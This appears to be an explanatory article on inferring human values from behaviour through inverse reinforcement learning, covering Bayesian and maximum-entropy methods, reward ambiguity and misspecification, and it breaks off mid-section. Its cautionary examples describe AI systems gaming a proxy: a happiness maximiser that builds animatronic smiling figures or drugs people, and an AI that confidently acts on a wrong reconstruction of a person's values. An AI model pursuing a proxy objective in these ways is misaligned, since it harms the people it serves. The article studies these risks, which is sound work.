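# Inferring human values from actions and other evidence, and the risk of acting on a single reconstruction

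## Background: inferring values from what a person does

An AI system that serves a particular person needs a description of what that person wants. The person can write one, but most people find this difficult and leave out things they care about. The AI can instead infer it from evidence such as what the person does, says, corrects and chooses. In machine learning, the most studied form of this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which works out a goal from observed behaviour. Economists have worked on almost the same problem for decades, using workers' job choices or shoppers' purchases to estimate preferences they cannot observe directly.

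The same evidence usually fits several accounts of a person's values. An AI that picks the most likely one and pursues those values hard may do a lot of damage if that account is wrong. How serious this risk is depends on the details of the inference.

### The basic terms

The *principal* is the person whose values the AI should serve. One example is Alice, who eats either cake or toast every evening and has an AI that buys her groceries. Her *values* are whatever makes some outcomes better than others for her. For instance, she may enjoy cake and also want to stay healthy.

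A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is, such as 1 for cake and 0 for toast. A *policy* is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation, such as "eat cake if there is any in the house, otherwise make toast". If Alice follows this policy, her reward function describes what she is trying to get by doing so.

The *planner* is the process, rational or flawed, that turns a person's values into actions. On a good evening Alice compares the cake with the toast and takes the one she likes better, but when she is tired she takes whatever is at the front of the fridge. Her values are the same on both evenings, but her behaviour may differ. An observer sees only the behaviour, so any inference about Alice's values has to assume something about her planner.

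A *reconstruction* is a candidate account of the principal's values that fits the evidence, usually written as a reward function. For example, if Alice chooses cake every day for a week, "Alice likes cake better than toast" is a reconstruction that fits her choices.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone strongly optimises for it. Test scores are a fair guide to what pupils have learned until a school starts paying teachers based on them. Teachers then drill pupils for the test, and scores can rise without pupils learning more than before.

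### Why infer values instead of writing them down

Some tasks have an obvious reward function. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program that optimises it becomes very good at chess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts this with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what reward a programmer should write. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), even putting a peg in a hole needs a non-trivial reward function if the robot has only camera images. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says that for tasks of this kind it is extremely hard to write a reward that no agent could maximise in an unintended way.

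Goodhart's law explains much of the trouble. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, and then build an AI that maximises the amount of happiness recognised. Among people alive today, looking happy goes along with being someone whose happiness matters. But the easiest way to get a very high count is to manufacture huge numbers of tiny animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The goal includes the number of smiling things but not their size or moral worth, so the AI sacrifices both wherever this raises the count. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares thinks patching does not help much. If the designer requires real humans, the AI can drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, because it is still maximising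 the same count.

The AI in that story is far more capable than its designers, but the mechanism doesn't require that. Soares also describes a simple evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell used to design an oscillating circuit. In a simulation with every feature people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

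Learning the reward from evidence does not automatically avoid this problem. Soares points out that an AI trained on examples of happy people (rated high) and suffering people (rated low) might again come to value anything human-shaped that looks happy, because nobody thought to include an animatronic figure with a low rating. Still, the principal no longer has to state every relevant consideration in advance. Behaviour can provide information about things the principal would never have thought to mention, and an AI that knows its evidence is incomplete can look for more.

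Even where copying a person's behaviour would be easier, inferring a reward function can be more useful, because a copied policy may not work when circumstances change. If Alice moves to a flat without a toaster, a rule that includes "otherwise make toast" no longer works, but an AI that knows how much she likes various foods can work out a new rule. Ramachandran and Amir gave this as a main argument for the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), where they described the reward function as generally the most compact and transferable description of a task.

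Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower one would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car buyers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they wanted, then computed how the same buyers would act under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function represents how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by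 16 to 24%.

How much an AI needs to infer about a person's values depends on the AI's purpose. An AI that only imitates Alice can do no better than she does. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* uses its title phrase for the larger aim of learning what people care about well enough that an AI could pursue it more capably than they do. For that, the AI has to distinguish what Alice wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, so it needs a good account of her planner as well as her behaviour.

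Stuart Russell posed the problem of IRL in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), intended both for learning skills from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Russell later gave the idea a much larger role. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argued that fixed objectives will become increasingly untenable in real applications because people cannot specify them completely and correctly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out his alternative as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

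### From a single choice to a posterior

To learn anything from Alice's choices, the AI needs an *observation model*: an assumption about how likely a person with given values is to produce a given piece of evidence. If the AI assumed that Alice always takes the better option, a single evening of toast would rule out every reconstruction on which she likes cake more, however many evenings of cake came before it. People are not that consistent. The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people choose better options exponentially more often:

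P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each option's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all options gives the probabilities. β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose cake is worth 1 more to Alice than toast. With β = 0 she picks at random and takes cake half the time. With β = 0.5 she takes it on 62% of evenings, with β = 2 on 88%, and with β = 5 on more than 99%. These figures depend only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 5 for cake and 4 for toast would give the same results.

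The exponential form has two standard derivations, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that they lead to the same model. Economists assume that each option has a fixed reward plus a random shock that only the chooser observes. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, and the person always takes the option with the highest total, the choices come out in the proportions above. Machine-learning researchers assume that the person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the choice. When their scales match, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from any record of choices which one is correct.

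They explain Alice's choice differently, though. On the economists' account, her evening of toast may have been exactly right for her mood. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat a choice like that as a random mistake. The formula is not a finding about human psychology in either case. Ramachandran and Amir justify their version by saying that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with.

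Now suppose that Alice has picked cake over toast on 9 of 10 evenings, and that the AI is considering two reconstructions:

- Hypothesis A: cake is worth 1 more to Alice than toast.
- Hypothesis B: toast is worth 1 more to Alice than cake.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. With β = 2, an evening of cake has probability 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B, and an evening of toast has probability 0.12 under A and 0.88 under B. If each evening's choice depends only on Alice's values and not on what she ate the night before, the AI can multiply the probabilities for each evening. Any particular sequence of nine cakes and one toast then has a probability of about 0.038 under A and about 4 in a billion under B.

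*Bayes' rule* combines these likelihoods with whatever the AI believed beforehand, its *prior*. For two hypotheses the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood of A ÷ likelihood of B)

Each cake choice multiplies the odds of A by 0.88 ÷ 0.12, which is e² or about 7.4, and each toast choice divides them by the same number. The one toast choice cancels one of the nine cake choices, so the ten evenings multiply the odds by e¹⁶, or about 9 million. If the AI initially considered A and B equally probable, it now considers A about 9 million times as probable as B. The AI's *posterior* is the set of probabilities it gives to the reconstructions after taking the evidence into account.

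The prior matters little in this case. An AI that initially considered B a thousand times more likely than A would still end up favouring A by nearly 9,000 to 1. The choice of β matters much more. With β = 0.5, the same ten evenings multiply the odds by only e⁴, about 55, and with β = 0 they carry no information. The figure of 9 million also compares only A and B, and a third hypothesis might predict Alice's choices just as well as A does.

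### From single choices to sequences

Most of people's choices are linked, because people do things now for the sake of something later. An observer who ignored this would often get their values backwards. Suppose the cake has run out, and Alice can either walk to the bakery in the rain and have cake tomorrow, or stay in and have toast tomorrow. If she walks, an AI that looked only at immediate reward would conclude that she likes walking in the rain, when she actually finds it unpleasant and does it for the cake.

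IRL describes the situation as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function is unknown. For any candidate reward function, one can compute Q*, the value of taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

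Suppose the walk gives Alice a reward of −0.3, the food she likes less gives her 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under hypothesis A, walking has a Q* of −0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.6 and staying in has a Q* of 0. Under hypothesis B, walking has a Q* of −0.3 and staying in has a Q* of 0.9. The AI uses the Boltzmann formula as before, with Q* in place of the immediate reward. With β = 2, Alice walks with probability 0.77 if A is true and 0.08 if B is true. One wet walk to the bakery multiplies the odds of A by about 9, so it is slightly stronger evidence than her choosing cake on one evening.

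This is *Bayesian IRL*, the method of Ramachandran and Amir. It rests on two assumptions about the person: that they are trying to collect as much reward as they can, and that their policy does not change over time. The second assumption allows the AI to multiply the probabilities of successive actions, as with Alice's ten evenings. For a sequence of states and actions, the posterior probability of a reward function R is then

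P(R | behaviour) ∝ exp(β × sum of Q* over the observed actions) × prior of R

when one treats the normalising factor as a constant, as Ramachandran and Amir do. In 2011 Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the likelihood in a fuller form that divides, at each step, by the total over the available actions. The bakery calculation uses that form.

The AI can use the prior to bring in outside knowledge. If it has none, it can treat every reward within some range as equally likely. If most states are probably neutral for the person, it can use a prior concentrated near zero. Ramachandran and Amir also tried a prior for adventure games, where a player explores a dungeon for treasure. This prior linked the rewards of neighbouring states, because a detail such as whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

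There are infinitely many possible reward functions, so an AI cannot list them with their probabilities as it can with A and B. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples. Their algorithm starts from a random reward function, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it depending on how much more or less probable the new reward function is. Over many steps, the algorithm visits reward functions about in proportion to their posterior probability. They tested the method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using simulated experts that had not quite finished learning or that planned slightly less far ahead than the problem's full time horizon. Neither kind of expert chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, but the method still recovered the true rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. This is encouraging, though these experts came reasonably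 close to acting well.

The other standard form, *maximum-entropy IRL*, applies the exponential to a whole path at once. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take its reward to be a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average counts in the observed behaviour. Their method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preferences beyond what the counts require. In a world without chance events, the answer is

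P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

To find the weights, the algorithm computes the feature counts that the current weights predict, compares them with the observed counts, and adjusts the weights until the counts match. If drivers turn left less often than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns.

An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how the maximum-entropy model differs from one that works action by action. Three equally good routes lead from one place to another. One leaves the starting point by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. A model that assigns probabilities at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, because the two roads at the start are equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In a junction-by-junction model, the best overall plan may not be the most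 probable one, which can mislead an AI that infers reward from behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and a road network of over 300,000 segments. The task was to predict a trip's route from its start and end. On average, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for assuming that drivers take the fastest route. They report that the maximum-entropy model's advantage is statistically significant, but most of its gain over the fastest-route assumption came from learning the drivers' preferences, which both models do.

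The path formula needs a correction when chance plays a part. Suppose a shortcut sometimes leads to the goal and sometimes to a bad outcome. Gleave and Toyer show that multiplying the path formula by the probabilities of chance events implies that the person is risk-seeking. If the reward is high enough, the formula can assign a high probability to the path where the shortcut works, even though the person can't choose whether it does. The corrected version, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's own choices, given what they know at the time. It again gives an exponential rule for each action, close to the one in Bayesian IRL, except that it assumes the person's future choices will also be somewhat random.

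The more important difference between the two standard forms is that Bayesian IRL returns a posterior over many reward functions, while maximum-entropy IRL usually returns a single set of weights, the one that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Choi and Kim proved that these weights are the peak of a Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. Finding the single answer takes much less computation. According to Gleave and Toyer, as of 2022 researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, while methods from the maximum-entropy family had learned rewards for the continuous control of simulated robots.

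### What an AI can do with the posterior

An AI can use its posterior in three ways. The first is to keep the whole posterior and judge each action by how it would turn out under every reconstruction that still has some probability. Suppose Alice's AI started by giving hypotheses A and B equal probability, and has seen only one evening, on which she chose cake. It now gives A a probability of 88% and B 12%, and it can consider both before it fills the freezer with cake.

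It can average the posterior into a single reward function, weighting each reconstruction by its probability. After the one evening, the average reward for cake is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76 higher than for toast. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, in the environment the evidence came from, the best policy for this average reward also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior.

The AI can instead keep only the single most probable reconstruction, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Alice's AI would then act as though cake were worth exactly 1 more than toast and drop hypothesis B. It would do this after one evening, when B still had a 12% chance of being true, as well as after ten, when the chance was about one in 9 million.

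## Why the same actions fit many different values

The odds of 9 million to 1 in favour of hypothesis A came from comparing it with a single rival. Other reconstructions predict Alice's evenings exactly as well as A, so watching more evenings of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Some of these would remain possible even if Alice were perfectly rational, because the same behaviour can be best under different reward functions. Others arise because the AI does not know her planner, and they are much harder to rule out.

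### Rewards that a rational person's behaviour cannot separate

The simplest cases are changes of scale and of zero point. If Alice always takes the better option, doubling the reward of every food doesn't change her choices, and neither does adding 5 to each. If she is Boltzmann-rational, her choices depend on β times the difference in reward, so an AI that doubles the rewards and halves β predicts the same choices. These changes don't alter the order of her preferences, and an AI that serves only Alice can ignore them. But an AI that had to weigh her cake against a neighbour's sleep would need to know how large her rewards are compared with the neighbour's.

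*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In effect, Alice gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back when she leaves. Over a sequence of moves the bonuses cancel, and the only thing left is −Φ of the state she started in, which is the same whatever she does. Every plan from a given start gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

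Alice's walk to the bakery shows how much shaping can change the reconstructed values. Under hypothesis A, walking in the rain is worth −0.3, eating cake the next day is worth 1, eating toast is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If the state "there is cake in the house" has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, the walk becomes worth −0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.6, eating the cake becomes worth 1 − 1 = 0, and eating toast while there is cake in the house becomes worth −1. According to this shaped reconstruction, Alice enjoys walking in the rain and eats cake only to avoid eating toast while there is cake in the house. But the total value of walking is still 0.6 and that of staying in is still 0, so with β = 2 she still walks with probability 0.77.

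*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping for a different purpose. Designers often reward partial progress to help an agent learn faster, and some well-known bugs came from added rewards that were not potential shaping. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is sure to leave the best policies unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens that result.

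When the environment, β and the discount factor are known, shaping is the only ambiguity left in the reward function of a person who chooses by the exponential rule. Kang sets out the theorem, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, that two reward functions over states and actions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. A perfectly rational person's choices reveal less. If Alice ate cake every evening, she might value it 0.01 more than toast or 100 more. A noisy chooser sometimes picks the option they value less, and how often they do so shows how close the options are in value.

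### When the leftover ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether this ambiguity is harmful. Even unlimited data from one source only narrows the reward down to a group of functions, all of which would have produced the same data. If every function in the group leads to the same result in the intended use, the AI can safely pick any of them. For example, an AI planning for Alice in the circumstances where it watched her can use any shaped version of her true reward.

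The AI may go wrong if it carries the reward to a new environment. Suppose it has stored the shaped rewards in a table, with 0.6 for walking to the bakery and 0 for staying in, and then the bakery closes. Walking now gets Alice wet and leaves her with toast. Under hypothesis A that is worth −0.3, but the table still has 0.6, so the AI sends her out in the rain. The shaping had added 0.9 to the reward for walking because cake used to follow. If the AI had recorded rewards by where each action led, as the shaping formula does, it could have removed that 0.9 when the cake disappeared. Ng and colleagues' guarantee holds in every environment, but it needs a correctly shaped reward for every possible move, including moves the AI has never seen anyone make.

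Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In Kang's example of when to replace bus engines, the model includes the cost of a new engine, and the observed choices determine everything else. For Alice, the AI could fix the reward for toast at 0 whether or not there is cake in the house. That rules out the shaped reconstruction, where toast was worth −1 in one case and 0 in the other. But if the fixed value is wrong, the calculation still produces an answer, which is a shaped version of the true reward and has the same weakness in a new environment.

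Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and potential instead. In adversarial IRL, proposed by Fu and colleagues in 2017, the AI fits the two as separate functions while a classifier is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Kang shows that this recovers the reward if four conditions hold: the reward depends only on the state, chance plays no part, the data cover a suitably connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

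### Values that have had no chance to show

A person's behaviour gives no direct evidence of how they value outcomes they could never bring about. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, the reward for an impossible move can take any value without affecting what an observer sees. Alice may care a great deal about a box of her late father's letters, but if nobody has ever suggested throwing them out, a reward function that ignores the letters fits her behaviour so far as well as one that values them highly. The difference matters once an AI starts tidying her house, because it might throw the letters out. An AI that can do things its principal never could will often face outcomes that the principal's past behaviour gives no direct evidence about.

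People may also be unsure of their own values. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that the suffering of farm animals matters as much as her own. If she maximises expected value, she acts like someone who is certain that it matters 30% as much. The two need different help, because only Alice would change her shopping after hearing a convincing argument. She might reveal her uncertainty by looking for such arguments, but only if she has the time and opportunity.

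Even when the AI knows someone's goal, it may not know what they believe about how to reach it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who sees an agent's decisions and how well they turn out, and who can assume that the agent is competent and does what it thinks best. In one example, the agent chooses between two treatments, P and Q, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two causal models match all the data perfectly, but they give different predictions once a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under one model, Q now gives an average score of 0.8 and P 0.2. Under the other, P gives 0.8 and Q 0.4. The observer can't tell which model the agent has in mind, so it can't predict which treatment the agent will choose. The paper is about predicting AI systems, but the same problem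 arises in predicting anyone who acts on a mental model of the world.

One response to this ambiguity is to describe the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal, rather than look for a single reward function. Some members of the set are useless. For example, it always includes a constant reward, because any behaviour is optimal if all outcomes are equally good.

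In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to people who make mistakes. Their method needs a limit ε for each demonstrator on how far that person falls short of the best possible expected reward. The AI then keeps the reward functions that respect every demonstrator's limit. Kim and colleagues proved that adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. The set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator visits situations that nobody else had visited and has a low enough ε. With enough coverage, it can come close to the set that a perfect demonstrator would have given, even if none of the demonstrators is close to perfect. The method still needs some other way to exclude the constant reward, and the guarantees assume that every ε is large enough not to rule out the true reward.

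### When the planner is unknown too

The choice of ε is an assumption about how well a person turns values into actions. Alice's evenings show how much can depend on it. Here is a third hypothesis:

- Hypothesis C: toast is worth 1 more to Alice than cake, but temptation adds 2 to cake at the moment of choice.

At that moment cake looks better by −1 + 2 = 1, as it does under hypothesis A. With β = 2, Alice takes cake on 88% of evenings under either hypothesis, so her choices don't change the odds between A and C. If the AI starts by giving A, B and C equal probability, then after the nine cakes and one toast it gives A and C almost exactly 50% each, and B about one chance in 18 million. It can now predict Alice's choices very well, but it cannot tell which food is better for her, because cake and toast have the same average reward across A and C.

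Watching Alice in another setting may not show which explanation is right. Suppose she can also order her dinner in the morning, when she is nowhere near the fridge, and she orders toast. This seems to support C strongly, but A still fits if her planner has a different flaw, such as a habit of overrating healthy food in the morning. Asking her might help, although the AI would then need to judge when her statements reflect her values.

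Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a rescue like this is always possible. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person actually follows. They also assume that the AI already knows this whole policy, so further observation could not help it.

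Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) is that policy. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it is given. So if the AI assumes nothing about planners, even perfect knowledge of Alice's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the ambiguity that comes from watching a rational person in too few environments, which an observer can resolve by watching that person in a wide enough range of them. The ambiguity in the theorem remains even though the policy already covers every situation.

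They then ask how badly an AI could do as a result. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the expected reward it collects and the most that any policy could have collected. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy π the AI might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R))

Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's actions. For example, suppose the AI buys either cake or toast, and each has a reward between −1 and 1. If it always buys cake, its regret is 2, the maximum, when cake is worth −1 and toast is worth 1. If it buys each food half the time, its regret is never more than 1, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

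This is a statement about the worst case, and an AI with sensible prior beliefs might give that case almost no probability. Researchers generally get around theorems of this type by using Occam's razor, the assumption that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper explaining why they think this approach fails for values.

### Why simplicity may not select the true pair

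They begin with three pairs that fit any person at all:

- The indifferent pair combines a reward of 0 for everything with a planner that always gives out the person's actual policy. Alice wants nothing and just behaves the way she does.
- The rational pair gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, with a greedy planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Since this collects the maximum at every step, Alice is fully rational and has never made a mistake.
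- The anti-rational pair reverses both parts of the rational pair. Everything Alice does has a reward of −1, and her planner always picks the worst action.

An AI that believed the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for Alice. If it believed the rational pair, it would never help her avoid an error, and if it believed the anti-rational pair, it would try to stop whatever she was about to do.

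Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This depends on the programming language, so they assume a reasonable one, in which a few basic operations never add more than a small constant c to the length. The operations include applying a planner to a reward function, wrapping a policy up as one of the three pairs above, and reversing the sign of both parts of a pair. They then prove two results:

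1. Each of the three pairs has a complexity within c of the simplest pair that fits the person's policy.
2. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), and the complexities of the two differ by at most c. Here −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative.

The first result holds because the simplest fitting pair already contains everything needed to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The second result means that if Alice's true values and planner have a short description, so do the opposite values paired with a planner that reverses them.

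To complete the argument, they need the true pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments for it. One is that any reasonable account of a person has to include the size of each of their biases. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to get such differences right, whereas the rational pair has no errors to describe. Another is that people disagree about what counts as irrational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple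 rule that turns behaviour into values, and nobody has found one.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result for the indifferent pair to measures that also count a program's running time. They do the same for the other two pairs under an extra assumption about what planners can take as input. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, since each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be similarly complex rules out these three pairs but still allows mixtures, such as one in which Alice is indifferent on weekdays and fully rational at weekends.

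### The comparison with physics

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and this rarely causes practical problems. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which discusses Armstrong and Mindermann's result, explains why the same ambiguity does cause problems when inferring values. For contrast, it describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could change the relative probability of the angel theory and Einstein's, but this doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer who believed in the angels would make all the same calculations.

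Hypotheses A and C will also always fit the person's actions equally well, but an AI that believed A would fill the kitchen with cake, while one that believed C would fill it with bread. A reader's comment under the essay gives more serious examples. Someone who drinks a lot of coffee may really want it, or may want to quit but be unable to wake up without it. Someone who has never taken heroin would probably want it after trying it, so an AI with a strange enough model of human error could conclude that avoiding heroin is a mistake.

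One objection to the complexity argument is that it would seem to apply to physics too. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann divide a policy into a planner and a reward function. A degenerate division is possible here too, in which the initial state is an empty void and a single law lists everything that then happens. If such pairs showed that we cannot identify someone's values by favoring simple explanations, they would seem to show that we cannot identify the laws of nature that way either, which few people would accept.

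The objection is to the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think that the true pair is complex, but their argument requires a different claim, that the pair is more complex than the simplest way of producing the policy. Perhaps the shortest program that behaves like Alice runs her real planner on her real values. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain this program plus some extra code, which would make them slightly longer. A slight difference could be enough, because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. An advantage of only 20 bits would make the true pair about a million times more probable than a given rival.

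One answer is that the true pair has to determine both the policy and how far each of Alice's actions falls short of what would be best for her. Unless some simple rule derives these errors from the policy, a program that produces both must be longer than one that produces the policy alone. Nobody knows of such a rule, but that is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has a short program for human behaviour either.

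It seems that the conjecture is open and that the proved results do not settle what a simplicity prior would favour. This is little comfort to someone building an AI, because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the shortest program for Alice's behaviour may well be a description of her brain, with no part labelled as her values. Someone would still have to decide which parts of that description an AI should serve and which it should correct for.

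Looking inside the person's head does not avoid that decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who stays in with a hand that loses only if her opponent holds four tens. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, have guessed from his confidence that he has the four tens, and want to flatter him by losing. These goals are opposites. If she were a computer program with a variable called "card estimate", reading the code could settle the matter only if the variable meant what its name suggests, and neurons are not labelled. According to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, even knowing an agent's full algorithm is not enough to deduce its reward function or how rational it is.

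### How people manage it, and normative assumptions

But people work out what others want all the time. If a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, people think he is angry and don't seriously consider that he might be calm but bad at showing it. People's guesses about each other often agree, and they make reasonably good predictions. This looks like a direct counterexample to the theorem.

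Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as well, so people must be using assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* describes these assumptions as a built-in theory of mind that is quite similar from one human to another. When people apply it to themselves, they get much the same results as when others apply it to them. This theory of mind also makes inferring values feel easier than it is. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this with explaining lightning by saying that Thor is angry. People find this explanation simpler than electromagnetism because they already have the machinery for understanding anger. For an agent without that machinery, it is far more complicated. The essay argues that an AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude, without making any factual error, that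 people are fully rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a *normative assumption*: an assumption about a person's reward function or planner that no observation could establish, and that favours some ways of dividing the person's behaviour over others. Here are two examples:

- People choose better when they are calm and the temptation is out of reach. With this assumption, Alice's morning order for toast counts in favour of hypothesis C.
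- An irrelevant number should not affect what something is worth to a person. With this assumption, the effect of the social security digits is an error, while paying more for chocolate that tastes better is a preference.

Both seem obviously right to most people, so it is easy to forget that they are assumptions. Another assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that what Alice chooses most often is best for her. It let the AI rule out hypothesis B so quickly, and it would also rule out C if the AI applied it without allowing for temptation.

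The limit ε that Kim and colleagues use has the same role. Over the ten evenings, Alice lost an average of 0.1 an evening if A is true, because she had toast once when cake was worth 1 more. If B or C is true, she lost an average of 0.9. A limit of 0.5 an evening rules out B and C, while a limit of 0.9 allows all three. Her choices do not show which limit is correct.

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data. Many sets of assumptions are stronger than assuming nothing but weaker than assuming that people are rational apart from random noise. Engineers already supply such assumptions, often without noticing. Someone who trains a program to detect clickbait has to collect examples of articles that people click on but do not want to read. Choosing those examples takes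 a judgement about what readers want, which the clicks alone could not have provided. Most people would probably agree with the choices in ordinary cases. Agreement is less likely between cultures, and human intuition is a poor guide to what people would want in circumstances that no human has ever been in.

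## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

If an AI's observation model allows for temptation, its posterior at least shows that the AI can't tell whether Alice prefers cake (hypothesis A) or prefers toast but gives in to temptation (hypothesis C).

Suppose that C is true, but the AI's observation model is plain Boltzmann rationality, which doesn't account for temptation. The model can represent Alice liking toast better only through hypothesis B, which predicts that she will mostly eat toast. After nine cakes and one toast, the AI considers A about 9 million times as probable as B. After ten more evenings with the same split, it considers A about 79 trillion times as probable.

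This mismatch between the observation model the AI assumes and how the evidence arose is called *misspecification*. More data makes the AI more confident in the wrong reconstruction. Checking its predictions doesn't reveal the problem, because the AI correctly predicts that Alice will eat cake on 88% of evenings.

### Three things an AI can get wrong about a person

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways in which this can happen.

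The AI may mistake a person's reflex for a deliberate action. Suppose it learns from a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If software labels the blow a deliberate action, it is already being treated as evidence of the pilot's values. The AI can't correct this from the data, because it never observes the mental processes that led to the blow.

The model may also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has closed, an AI that assumes they knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk, when they actually wanted a drink.

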